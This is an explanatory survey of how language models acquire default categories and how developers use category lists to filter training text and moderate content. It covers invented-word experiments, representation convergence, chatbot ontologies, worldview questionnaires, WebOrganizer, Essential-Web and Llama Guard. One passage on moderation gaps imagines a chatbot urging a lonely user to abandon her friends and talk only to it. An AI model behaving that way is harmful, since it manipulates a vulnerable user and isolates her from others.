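Inconsistent detail also makes free-text answers hard to count. A model might describe three photographs of herring gulls as "bird", "gull" and "herring gull". Anyone using it for a wildlife survey would have to choose a level of detail for the results, and could not tell from "bird" which species the first photograph showed.

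## Categories that language models learn from text and use by default, 2023–2026

A language model learns to treat things as alike when people describe them in the same terms, even if it answers in free text and has no list of labels. Nobody writes these groupings down, so they are harder to inspect than ImageNet's folders or a hospital's race codes. They also help determine a chatbot's answers when the user doesn't ask for an alternative.

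### Learning categories that no sentence names

People who hear that robins have sesamoid bones expect sparrows to have them too, but are much less sure about whales. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models learn to make such inferences from ordinary next-word training. They invented eight things, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", and gave them meaningless properties such as "gruffles deakly", because a model tested on real animals might already have read about sparrows' bones.

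They arranged the eight things in a hidden tree that splits into two halves, each of which splits into two pairs. Each thing has six shared properties, and things closer together in the tree have more of these properties in common.

| Position of two things in the tree | Properties in common |
|---|---|
| Same pair | 6 |
| Same half, different pairs | 4 |
| Different halves | 2 |

Each training sentence linked one thing with one property, in patterns such as "Research confirms that bisder gruffles deakly." No sentence mentioned a pair, a half or any other category. The researchers mixed these sentences with the usual training text of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and continued training the models for 5,000 steps. The invented text made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens.

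To test whether a model had learned the pairs, the researchers gave one member of a pair an extra property, "chubbles bragely", and never mentioned it together with the other member, the partner. Each of the six things outside the pair also got an extra property of its own. The partner never appeared with any of these seven properties, so a model that had only memorised the sentences would have no reason to prefer one of them. A model that had learned the pairs should prefer "chubbles bragely". The researchers measured the preference as follows:

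advantage = log p(pair's property | partner) − average of log p(outsider's property | partner)

The result is an average over 12 sentence patterns, ten of which never appeared in the training sentences. In a hypothetical example, if a model gives the pair's property a probability of 4% and each outsider's property 1%, the advantage is log 4, or about 1.39. A model that ignored the pairs would score about zero.

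Models from both families came to favour the pair's property. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, the preference disappeared, so the models must have learned it from the pattern of shared descriptions.

The tree also appeared in the models' internal states. The researchers took the values that a middle layer computed for each name, paired similar names, and then matched the pairs. This reproduced the hidden tree exactly for an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights and almost exactly for a smaller Pythia model. It failed for the same models before exposure to the invented text. The method always produces a tree of this shape, so it could not have revealed a different structure, but the correct arrangement was only one of 315 possible ones.

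### Size, forgetting and conflicting schemes

Larger models generalised less when all the models were trained on the same amount of invented text. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorise each fact quickly and so has less need to group things, whereas a small one learns more efficiently by picking up what a pair has in common. In the Pythia family, larger models did memorise the facts faster. The largest commercial models may still generalise, because developers usually train larger models on more text. Models trained on a larger amount of ordinary text before the experiment also generalised more.

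Once the invented sentences were no longer in the training data, the models lost both the facts and the grouping within a few hundred steps. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model one tree and then a second that paired the same names differently. The model gradually forgot the first grouping, but it learned the second less well than a model that had never seen the first. Developers who retrain a model after an official classification changes could face a similar problem.

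A prompt can change the grouping without retraining. The researchers trained models on the shared properties alone, then introduced the extra properties in the prompt. The models applied the pairs they had learned to these new properties. When the prompt implied a different grouping enough times, the models followed that one instead. Users can therefore correct an outdated category in the prompt, but a misleading document there can also override a good one.

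These experiments used a small, tidy tree, whereas real categories overlap and have exceptions. The invented facts also appeared in every batch of training text, far more regularly than a rare fact appears on the web. The researchers repeated the main test with batches 32 times larger, which cut the invented text to roughly 0.1% of the tokens. The model still favoured the pair's property but learned to do so more slowly.

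The results suggest that deleting a category's name from the training text might not remove the category from the model. If newspapers describe migrants from several countries in the same terms, a model could extend a claim about one group to the others, even if no article grouped them.

### Do models discover the world's own categories?

A model's groupings might come from the world more than from the people who wrote about it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and a network that learns from enough of them should recover the structure of the world that produced them. If so,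 the category schemes in any one dataset would matter less as models improve.

To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with the language model, then counted the neighbours the two lists shared. A picture with three matches among its ten nearest neighbours would score 0.3. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled each other more.

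Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect models' internal representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Larger models can represent more possible solutions, which makes them more likely to reach the same best one. Finally, networks tend to settle on simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly, which further narrows the range. The researchers acknowledge that different kinds of data may limit convergence, since touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

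They also found that CLIP, an image model trained on captions, matched language models more closely than the other vision models did, but the match weakened after further training on ImageNet's inherited labels. Training on a fixed label list can therefore reduce the structure a model shares with other models.

### Correcting the measurements

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual measurements exaggerate convergence in two ways. First, larger models represent each item with more numbers, and some similarity measures rise with that count even when the models have nothing in common. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Larger models have more layers, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

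To correct for this, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, then repeated the comparison many times. They counted similarity as real only if it exceeded what the shuffled data produced. They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures, and checked how closely each measure tracked the language models' ability.

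| Measure of similarity | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Overall structure (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Overall structure (Procrustes distance) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Better models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but they do not agree on how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues describe this as a refinement of the original hypothesis. Agreement about neighbours is enough to put whippets beside greyhounds, but it doesn't settle where a broad category should end or how different two groups are, which are the questions that matter for a diagnosis or a racial category.

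Researchers still disagree about what the remaining similarity means. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) supports a strong version of the hypothesis. It extends work that translated one model's representations into another's without matched examples, applying the idea to brain scans of people who had looked at different pictures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) counters that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to, and that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only under the neighbour measure.

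The other two critiques are philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but denies that they can converge on the probability of events in the world, the endpoint Huh and colleagues describe, because that probability is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structures are not enough to show that two models represent one reality, because some of the similarity may be spurious correlation.

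Part of the agreement could also arise because the models learned the same human habits from shared sources. People chose what to photograph for Wikipedia and wrote the captions, and most language models learn from much of the same web text. This is unlikely to explain all of the agreement, since vision models trained without labels or captions also align with language models. But even those models learned from photographs whose subjects people chose. A stronger test would be to train models on text from communities that classify the same things differently and check whether the models still converge.

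The hypothesis is most convincing for things like dogs and trees, whose similarities show up in pictures as well as in words. It is less convincing for "debtor", "fraud" or "direct patient care", because people created these categories and can change them.

### Models' concepts and people's concepts

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' categories with human judgements. It used three psychology datasets from the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 everyday categories such as furniture, fruit and birds. People had rated how good an example of its category each item was. An orange is a typical fruit, for instance, while a squash is not.

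The researchers took the internal values that more than 40 language models compute for these words and grouped them into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical groups. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. Model size had little effect on the score. BERT, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, which are older still and learn only from which words occur near each other, scored nearly as high as modern models.

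The models matched people's judgments less well within categories. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is. If a model's representations had the same structure, its values for "robin" should be closer to its values for "bird" than its values for "penguin" are. The correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.15 for most models that generate text, and 0.38 for BERT. The correlations were even lower in the layers that separated the categories best.

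This test may underestimate the models because it mainly used the values a model assigns to a word before processing any context. A chatbot might still rank birds sensibly if asked. The researchers also needed access to internal values, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress meaning more efficiently than people do, at the expense of nuance. They base this on a score that combines the number of bits needed to identify an item with how widely the items in each group are spread. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories. But the comparison favours the models' clusters, because the researchers made them with a method designed to minimise spread, while people did not choose their categories with a model's internal values in mind.

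The finding about broad categories is better supported, and it fits the results of the experiment with invented words. One model, OLMo-7B, had developed most of its agreement with human categories by training step 100,000 of 557,000. Ordinary text evidently contains strong evidence of broad human categories, which a model learns early.

Agreement with people does not prove that a category exists in nature. One of the 1970s datasets includes the bat as an atypical bird, so a model that grouped bats with mammals, as zoologists do, would match the data less well than one that placed them near birds.

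### Pictures of trees without roots

A model can represent many ways of grouping things and still use only one of them unless a user asks for another. Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025), in *Ontologies in Design*, looked for such defaults in chatbots. Drawing on Hacking and the anthropologist Annemarie Mol, they use "ontology" more broadly than Gruber did, to mean what people allow themselves to think or talk about. They distinguish a system's ontology from its values. Someone auditing an image generator's values might check which countries' trees it draws, while someone auditing its ontology would check what it treats as part of a tree.

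Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025) describes how Haghighi asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree and received a single trunk with spreading branches and no roots. Adding "I'm from Iran" produced a tree with stereotypically Iranian patterns in a desert, still without roots. Roots appeared only after a prompt that began "everything in the world is connected".

Roots are usually underground, so a picture of a tree without them is a sensible answer to most requests. One short sentence was enough to add them, so their absence is a default that a user can override, but only if the user thinks to ask for roots. Haghighi and colleagues think the omission matters because a tree without roots looks like a separate object, whereas a botanist might picture it exchanging minerals with the fungi around it.

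### Fourteen questions for four chatbots

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard 14 questions. Some were about what an ontology is, others were about the chatbots' own assumptions, and one was "What is a human?"

Bard replied that no single definition of a human is universally accepted, and both Bard and GPT-4 sorted their definitions under headings such as biology and culture. Yet all the definitions started from the idea of a human as a biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only when the researchers told it to consider non-Western philosophies. In answers to other questions, none of the chatbots used any idea of a human except the biological individual.

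The chatbots also described philosophies in uneven detail. They listed Western traditions separately, as individualist, humanist or rationalist, and rarely labelled them "Western". They usually grouped non-Western ones under broad headings such as "Indigenous ontologies" and "African ontologies". The imbalance resembles the one in Dewey's theology class. There were exceptions, such as when Bard and GPT-4 both mentioned Asase Yaa, Mother Earth in the cosmology of the Akan people.

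Treating people as biological individuals is a reasonable default for medical questions, but it may limit other advice. Haghighi and colleagues give the example of therapy software, which may never suggest healing as part of a community or through a spiritual tradition if it treats people as separate individuals.

The researchers argue that adding more varied training text would not solve the problem, because the chatbots could already describe the alternatives when asked. Post-training may be part of the cause, because raters usually choose between answers that a model has already written. If every candidate answer starts from the biological individual, raters cannot reward one that starts from something else. Asking a model to criticise its own assumptions did not help much, because the alternatives it offered tended to be generalisations.

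The evidence for this is thin. The researchers asked each chatbot each question only once, although chatbots can answer differently each time. They developed the questions in conversation with GPT-3.5, one of the systems they then tested, and interpreted the answers themselves. They say they wanted to raise questions, not to measure how often the defaults occur. All four systems are now out of date.

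The chatbots' statements about themselves are even weaker evidence. Bard generated the claim that its "internal model of the world refines and adjusts" as it encounters new data, but a conversation does not change a model's weights. Its account of its own ontology is only more generated text, so it is not direct evidence of a default in the way that its definition of a human is. A proper replication would put each question to current models many times, in several wordings and languages, and have people classify the answers without knowing which system produced them.

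### Assumptions in the software around a model

Developers also build categories into the programs that use language models. Haghighi and colleagues examined Generative Agents, an experimental system in which a language model writes the actions and conversations of 25 characters in a simulated town. Because the model can't take in a character's whole history at once, the software selects memories to include in each prompt.

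The software selects a character's memories by how recent, relevant to the present situation and important they are. The language model rates their importance. The developers' examples were a breakfast, which should score low, and the end of a relationship, which should score high. The model's default ratings of what matters in a life therefore affect which events the character can remember later. The software records only waking events, so dreams, which some traditions treat as important, cannot influence a character.

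Each character also has a one-paragraph description of who they are. A character will react if a user sets their stove on fire, but the description never changes, even after a disaster. Haghighi and colleagues suggest building such descriptions gradually from examples instead of fixing them at the start.

To test whether the characters behaved believably, the developers had compared them with people who played the same roles, and evaluators found the software's characters more believable. Stanford HAI presents this as a sign that definitions of human behaviour may have become too narrow for real people to meet. The researchers also consider a simpler explanation, that the people did badly because they had to act within the limits of someone else's character. The test provides little evidence about how people behave as themselves.

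Any program with limited space has to leave some memories out, so the three criteria are not a mistake in themselves. They are easy to inspect because the developers published the code, and another team could add a criterion or change the breakfast example in an afternoon. The language model's learned criteria for importance are harder to inspect or change because they are encoded in its weights.

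### Questionnaires about the world

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, measured defaults more systematically and in newer systems. They gave two psychological questionnaires to eight models from six companies, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and repeated each one ten times per model.

The first questionnaire has 18 items about whether the world is good, safe, enticing (worth exploring) and alive (intentional instead of mechanical). Earlier researchers had collected answers from 5,171 adults, so the models could be compared with people. On average, the models scored below the human mean on all four scales. The gap was largest for "alive" and smallest for "enticing". Claude Opus 5 was an exception, with scores close to the human mean on the other three scales.

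The comparison also uses a default group, adult volunteers who were mostly English speakers living in the United States. The models describe the world as less safe than this group does, but people in general may not share the group's view.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training to find out where the difference arises. Before post-training, the model scored within the human range for "good", "safe" and "alive". Afterward, it scored significantly lower on all three, near the other eight models. The two versions did not differ on "enticing". The researchers suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in users' requests may come to represent the world as more dangerous. They also cite a study of smaller models in which removing the effect of refusal training moved answers closer to people's.

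This is good evidence that post-training changed Llama's answers, because both versions started from the same weights. It does not show which part of post-training was responsible or whether other companies' methods have the same effect. The earlier version's human-like scores are weaker evidence than the drop after post-training, because each item is scored from 0 to 5 and a model answering at random would average 2.5, which could fall within the human range on some scales.

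### What a forced choice adds

The second questionnaire has 42 questions about human nature, knowledge, morality and similar subjects, with 119 possible positions in total. The models gave the same answers on about half of the positions. All of them described the world as complex, people as equal and interdependent, and the political order as unjust. They disagreed, for example, about whether morality has a transcendent source. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both Chinese models, endorsed collectivism.

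The agreement on interdependence seems to conflict with what Haghighi and colleagues found, but the questionnaire offered interdependence as an option, whereas Haghighi and colleagues asked chatbots to define a human without suggesting any answers. A model may select an idea from a list even though it would rarely raise it unprompted.

The questionnaire is also a closed label list, because the models had to choose among fixed positions, on average fewer than three per question. A model could not answer "it depends" or reject the question. The positions come from a scheme that the psychologist Mark Koltko-Rivera published in 2004, so the questionnaire can find only disagreements that his scheme includes. Experiments on facial expressions that offered a short list of emotions had the same weakness. No human norms exist for this second questionnaire, so nobody knows whether people would agree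 with each other more or less than the models did.

Small changes in context altered the answers. Telling the models that they were philosophers or AI agents had little effect on the first questionnaire, but a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and compassion raised the scores for "safe" and "alive". The same prompt shifted more than half of the positions on the second questionnaire. In another experiment, after two copies of the same model exchanged 60 messages without a set task, scores rose on all four scales of the first questionnaire, and the models became less likely to choose mechanistic explanations of the world.

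Lopez-Sola and colleagues take these results as evidence that models have worldviews deeper than the roles they play. But the answers vary with context, so the questionnaires may measure only how a model answers under particular conditions. Choosing between these readings would require testing whether the same internal state affects both a model's questionnaire answers and the advice it gives elsewhere. The researchers recommend this test but did not carry it out.

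### Bias or positionality

The word "bias" implies a standard from which something deviates. A gender classifier that labels a trans man "female" deviates from a clear standard, his own account of his gender. It is harder to say what an unbiased picture of a tree or definition of a human would be. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, therefore argue that "bias" is the wrong word for much of what language models do. They cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of the term.

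Murray-Rust and colleagues propose "positionality", a term from feminist philosophy for the idea that people always speak and know things from a particular place in society. Some researchers already publish statements about their own position in relation to the people they study. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that users treat a language model's output as speech and often trust it more than they should, so it is useful to ask what position the output expresses and who is responsible for it. They do not claim that the model is a person or can be held accountable.

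A website with a real-name policy might test for bias by checking whether its software wrongly rejects some groups' names more often than others. The website would be assuming that everyone knows what a "real name" is. Examining the policy's positionality means asking who decided what counts as a real name, and whether the site needs such a rule at all.

Several groups of people contribute to a language model's position. Murray-Rust and colleagues trace it through the text that people wrote, the selection of that text, post-training, the hidden instructions a company adds, the design of the application and the user's own conversation. At each stage they distinguish the position of the people doing the work, the behaviour they intended and the behaviour that resulted. For example, Te Hiku Media states its position openly and builds Māori language models under a licence that treats the language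 data as a treasure belonging to the community. But most companies keep their chatbots' instructions secret, so users cannot compare the intended position with the answers they receive.

This framework suits cases with no neutral answer. Under it, the statement that models have a bleak view of the world is incomplete without the words "compared with a mostly American sample of volunteers". The framework also draws attention to post-training and company instructions as well as training data, which is consistent with the comparison of the two Llama versions.

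The framework is less useful where a standard exists. A patient with an undetected collapsed lung needs to know the model's error rate, which a description of its developers' position would not provide. The framework also has no way to measure how often a default appears or whether a change has reduced it. A company could publish a thoughtful statement of its position without changing the product. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that bias can be measured in limited situations, such as the choice of gender in generated pictures, so the two terms can be used together. An auditor could count how often a chatbot defines a human as a separate individual, then ask the company whether it chose that default and why.

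## Category lists that sort training text and flag harmful content, 2023–2026

Language models learn many categories from text without anyone writing them down. Their developers still write category lists to choose which web pages a model learns from and to check users' messages and the model's answers for harmful content.

### Sorting web pages by topic and format

Much of the training text for language models comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that copies billions of web pages. The pages have no labels for subject or type. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, which labels each page with one of 24 topics, such as health, religion or transportation, and one of 24 formats, such as news article, tutorial or product page.

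The team started from older schemes, including a volunteer-run web directory and Google's advertising categories. They then had Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 405B apply draft categories to sample pages, and revised the list after reading its answers. They grouped rare subjects under shared topics, putting mathematics in "Science & Technology", philosophy in "Literature", and mining and farming in "Industrial". They also merged comment sections with discussion forums, because the model's choice between the two was often uncertain. The final list therefore depends partly on which categories Llama could distinguish.

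Running such a large model on the whole collection would have taken too much compute, so it labelled 100,000 pages and a smaller Llama model labelled a million. The team then trained two small classifiers, one for topics and one for formats, to reproduce these labels. The classifiers labelled a collection of 200 billion tokens.

The team checked the classifiers against the large Llama model on 10,000 other pages. They counted only pages where Llama gave its chosen label a probability of at least 75%, which left out 14% of the pages for topics and 21% for formats. On the rest, the classifiers matched Llama's topic 93.5% of the time and its format 91.8%. These figures measure only agreement with Llama, so if Llama put every page about philosophy under "Health", a classifier that did the same would score as correct.

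### From labels to a training mixture

Once pages have labels, a developer can decide how much of each category to train a model on. To find good proportions, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different random mixtures. They tested each model on MMLU, which has exam questions on many subjects, and HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They then used a statistical model to predict the best mixture for each test and for both together. The table shows each topic's percentage of the text.

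| Topic | Original collection | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1 | 26.3 | 2.3 | 25.5 |
| Home & Hobbies | 5.9 | 1.1 | 16.5 | 10.9 |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3 | 0.1 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
| Social Life | 4.8 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Literature | 4.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The team then trained larger models, with about 1.4 billion weights, and averaged their scores on nine tests. Models trained on the original proportions averaged 51.6%, and those trained on the best mixture of topics and formats averaged 54.6%. Changing only the topics gave 53.7%. Using 24 clusters of similar pages, which software formed without written categories, worked nearly as well, at 53.2%. The written list was more useful for formats, which the clusters mostly failed to separate.

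Many developers instead use a quality filter, which scores every page and keeps the highest-scoring ones. One popular filter, FineWeb-Edu, keeps pages that resemble those a language model rated as educational. It raised the average to 54.2%, or to 56.2% when combined with the new mixture. It also cut entertainment from 8.1% of the text to 1.6% and raised science and technology to 15.8%. When the team copied only the filter's proportions of subjects and formats and picked pages at random within them, they got 84% of its average gain. Much of what this filter measures as quality is therefore subject and format. For a second filter, DCLM-fasttext, copying the proportions produced only 35% of the gain.

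Wettig and colleagues warn that they predicted their mixtures from a few hundred very small models, and that the mixtures may not suit larger ones. The mixtures also depend on the tests, so a developer who cared about advice on friendship would have no reason to cut "Social Life" to 0.1%.

### A page that fits no topic

None of WebOrganizer's 24 topics covers dreams, and there is no "other" category. The language model is instructed to choose the best match, so it assigns one of the 24 topics even to a web page describing someone's dreams, just as the three-label skin classifier always assigns one of its three labels.

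The table combines invented probabilities for this page with the real proportions for MMLU. The experiments selected about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, or 15%. A page's chance of selection is therefore roughly 0.15 times its topic's share of the mixture, divided by the topic's share of the collection.

| Possible topic | Probability (invented) | Share of collection | Share of MMLU mixture | Chance of selection |
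|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Life | 0.30 | 4.8% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Religion (includes spirituality) | 0.25 | 4.8% | 3.7% | 12% |
| Health (includes mental health) | 0.20 | 6.5% | 14.0% | 32% |
| Literature | 0.15 | 4.9% | 1.5% | 5% |
| The other 20 topics | 0.10 | – | – | – |

The software keeps only the top label, "Social Life", so the page almost certainly drops out. With slightly different wording, the page might have been labeled "Health" and been about a hundred times more likely to stay in. The accuracy check would not reveal this problem, because it excluded pages whose top label had a probability below 75%.

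Wettig and colleagues suggest that allowing several labels per page could help with ambiguous cases. This would help more with a page about both religion and health than with a page that fits none of the categories.

### Dewey's numbers in Essential-Web

*Essential-Web v1.0* has a more detailed scheme, with twelve labels for each of 23.6 billion pages. Three labels give the page's subject in increasing detail. The others cover the type of page (in two versions), the kind of knowledge and thinking it shows, its depth of reasoning, education level and technical correctness, and any clutter or gaps left by the software that copied the page.

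The subject codes descend from the Dewey system through the Free Decimal Correspondence, which John Mark Ockerbloom, a digital library specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, first released in 2009. He wanted to let people use Dewey-like numbers without permission from OCLC, which owns the current system. According to *About the Free Decimal Correspondence*, a page on his website Everybody's Libraries, he began with Dewey's 1922 edition because its copyright had expired. He modernised the spelling, added subjects such as computer science, and checked how current libraries numbered their books. In *Free Decimal Correspondence*, Ockerbloom (2009) announced that the list covered every whole number from 000 to 999 that Dewey defines, and stressed that OCLC had not endorsed it.

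Essential-Web's ten top-level subjects closely match the ten main Dewey classes listed in *The Dewey Decimal Classification* (Mitchell and Vizine-Goetz, 2009). Essential-Web's code for mathematics is 51, the first two digits of Dewey's 1876 number for geometry. The religion class probably also keeps Dewey's emphasis on Christianity, because Ockerbloom tried to match current library practice. If so, a developer could select pages about the Bible with two digits but would need the less reliable third digit to separate Buddhism from Islam.

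Language models, rather than librarians, assigned the codes. Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, labelled 104.6 million pages, and a much smaller model trained to copy it then labelled the full collection in about a week. The developers compared the small model's labels with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,017 random pages. Each model could give two labels per field, and one shared label counted as agreement. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.88 for the first digit of the subject code, 0.81 for the second and 0.63 for the third, but only 0.27 for leftover clutter.

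Six people also labelled pages in four of the fields. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between pairs of people and from 0.48 to 0.74 between a person and a language model, and was 0.81 between two language models. The developers used this result to justify checking their labels against models instead of people. The language models applied the scheme more consistently than these six people did, but the models may share habits learned from similar text. A field's name may also overstate what its labels measure. A model with half a billion weights can hardly verify a proof, so "technical correctness" may reflect how rigorous a page looks rather than whether it is correct.

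To test whether the labels were useful, the developers trained a model partway on general text, then continued training it on pages they had selected by label. They compared this with continued training on pages from the DCLM collection, which an automatic quality filter had selected without subject labels.

| Test | Quality filter only | Essential-Web labels only | Labels and a quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
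| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 4.8% | 21.3% | 22.4% |
| Computer science (MMLU) | 32.0% | 29.0% | 47.0% |
| Medicine (MMLU) | 31.0% | 29.5% | 39.2% |
| Science and engineering (MMLU) | 27.7% | 29.1% | 34.5% |

Guessing would give 25% on the MMLU tests, so selecting pages by label alone helped the model little in those subjects. The large gains came from combining the labels with a quality score, although the two computer science selections also used somewhat different labels. In mathematics, the labels alone produced a big improvement, but FineMath, a specialist collection, reached 26.4%. Only 61.9% of FineMath's pages carried the mathematics label. Many of the others were about physics or economics, so selecting pages by that label alone would miss text that may help a model learn mathematics.

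### Comparing messages with a list of hazards

A moderation model checks whether a user's message or a chatbot's answer breaks a set of rules. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes Meta's moderation model of the same name, which is based on a taxonomy of risks and guidelines that define what text is permitted in each category. For instance, guidelines on weapons might allow a history of gunpowder but prohibit instructions for making a bomb.

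Llama Guard is a language model that reads the category descriptions along with the conversation, then generates "safe", or "unsafe" with the code of the category that the text violates. According to *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024), Meta trained it on examples labelled by its red team, the staff who look for ways a system can cause harm. Their judgement of borderline cases therefore influences how the model classifies text.

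The first Llama Guard used a sample taxonomy because no standard existed. Later versions follow a list from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. The December 2024 edition of that list has twelve hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content and specialised advice. Some companies still write their own lists. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes moderation models based on IBM's AI Risk Atlas and notes that the number of published risk taxonomies is growing.

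A shared list makes it possible to compare chatbots, but it also leaves some outputs uncovered. Suppose a chatbot repeatedly urges a lonely user to drop her friends and talk only to it. None of the twelve hazards clearly covers this, so a moderation model could apply the list correctly and still return "safe". *BELLS* (2024), a proposal for testing such models, notes that people discover new kinds of failure after every major AI release. It recommends testing moderation models on unexpected failures as well as known ones.

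The list also puts medical, legal and financial advice under one label, "Specialised advice", so a clinic that wants its chatbot to discuss medicines but not lawsuits cannot rely on that label alone.

### Policies written by the developer

With some newer moderation models, developers write a policy in ordinary language and supply it with each message. Llama Guard already allowed this to some extent, because developers could change the categories in its prompt. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, for this purpose, and the model outputs its reasoning before its decision.

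A support forum for people with eating disorders might let members describe their illness but not post target weights. A label such as "self-harm" may be too coarse to separate the two. With a written policy, the forum can state the rule directly and change it the same day, without collecting labelled examples or retraining a model. A clinic could also use a written policy to separate medical from legal advice.

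The developer still has to think of the problem, and the model has to interpret the words, for example to decide whether "I was happier ten kilos ago" counts as a target weight. A classifier has at least been trained on similar cases labelled by people. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading model.

WebOrganizer provides some evidence about consistency, although its categories were topics and formats instead of hazards. Reordering the categories and examples in the prompt, while keeping the definitions identical, changed about 2% of Llama 3.1 405B's topic labels and 3% of its format labels on pages where it had been confident. If a moderation model were equally sensitive, reordering its policy could change 20,000 decisions a day on a service with a million daily messages. Separate policies also make companies'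 figures hard to compare, since one company's "harassment" may include insults that another permits.

### Taxonomies written by language models

Language models can also write the category list. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, tested this in software engineering, where researchers often sort bugs or programmers' discussions into types. An earlier team had spent 328 hours building two taxonomies from 687 examples, while the automated methods took minutes to hours.

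The study used eight taxonomies from seven recent papers and gave two automated methods the same data. TnT-LLM has a language model summarise each example, then propose and revise categories in several rounds. CLIMB first groups similar examples with clustering software, then has a language model name the groups and arrange them in a hierarchy. The researchers ran each method with five language models.

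Three of those models then rated the taxonomies from 1 to 5 on criteria such as clarity and overlap. Their ratings agreed with those of two people about as well as the two people agreed with each other. The three models also sorted the examples into the finished categories, to test whether independent users would make the same choices.

| Measure | Human-written | TnT-LLM | CLIMB |
|---|---|---|---|
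| Average quality compared with human-written | – | 0.02 higher | 0.97 lower |
| Human categories with a close match | – | 87–90% | 77–85% |
| Agreement on the most detailed labels | 0.585 | 0.567–0.647 | 0.489–0.586 |

TnT-LLM's categories were about as good as the researchers' own by these measures. CLIMB's categories often overlapped, especially when examples that looked different had the same underlying cause. Clustering groups examples that look alike, so it worked better when the category was clear from a report's wording.

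The match with human categories is less impressive than it looks, because the measure accepts similar wording and does not penalise extra categories, and because the researchers had given each method the number of categories and levels in the human version. Even so, TnT-LLM produced more than three times as many categories as the human researchers for a set of discussions about quantum software. A stricter measure, which also compares how the categories nest, gave average similarities between 18% and 59%. Nakashima and colleagues chose recent papers to reduce the chance that the human taxonomies were in the language models' training data, but the newest models may have been trained on some of them.

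The agreement scores, which correct for chance, were moderate for the human-written taxonomies too. Agreement usually fell as the categories became more detailed. Only language models did the sorting, so the scores do not show whether programmers would apply the categories consistently.

### Whether a model's categories reach later models

If developers used a machine-written scheme to select training text, one model's categories could influence the next model. Parts of this loop already exist. WebOrganizer's designers merged two formats because of Llama's uncertainty, and classifiers that imitate Llama then helped select the training text for their experimental models. Essential-Web's labels for kinds of knowledge and thinking come from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to describe learning goals. Essential-Web's developers gave Qwen the names of these labels without definitions, so Qwen's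 use of them depends on what it had already learned about them.

In these experiments, the new model reads the selected pages but not their labels. If filtering by an earlier model's labels removed most pages about dreams, the new model could know less about dreams without learning to classify them as "Social Life". Neither project tested whether the new models drew the same boundaries between categories as the model that labelled their text. A direct test would have two language models write different category schemes for the same web pages, train a new model on the text selected with each scheme, and compare how the new models group things. The experiment with invented words such as "bisder" offers one way to compare them.

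## Methods for auditing the categories a model depends on, 2018–2026

An auditor can check the categories a model depends on by first reading the dataset's documents, then testing the labels and the model's answers, and finally looking inside the model. The early steps need no access to the model, and in the later ones the auditor can measure how much a category changes what the model does.

### Tracing a scheme's origin

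The first task is to find out who chose the categories and why. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheets supplied with electronic components. Among other things, the dataset's creators would state which groups of people it identifies and how, and whether the data came from direct observation, from the people themselves or from a model's guesses. They would also state whether they had kept the raw data, which anyone relabelling it under a new scheme would need.

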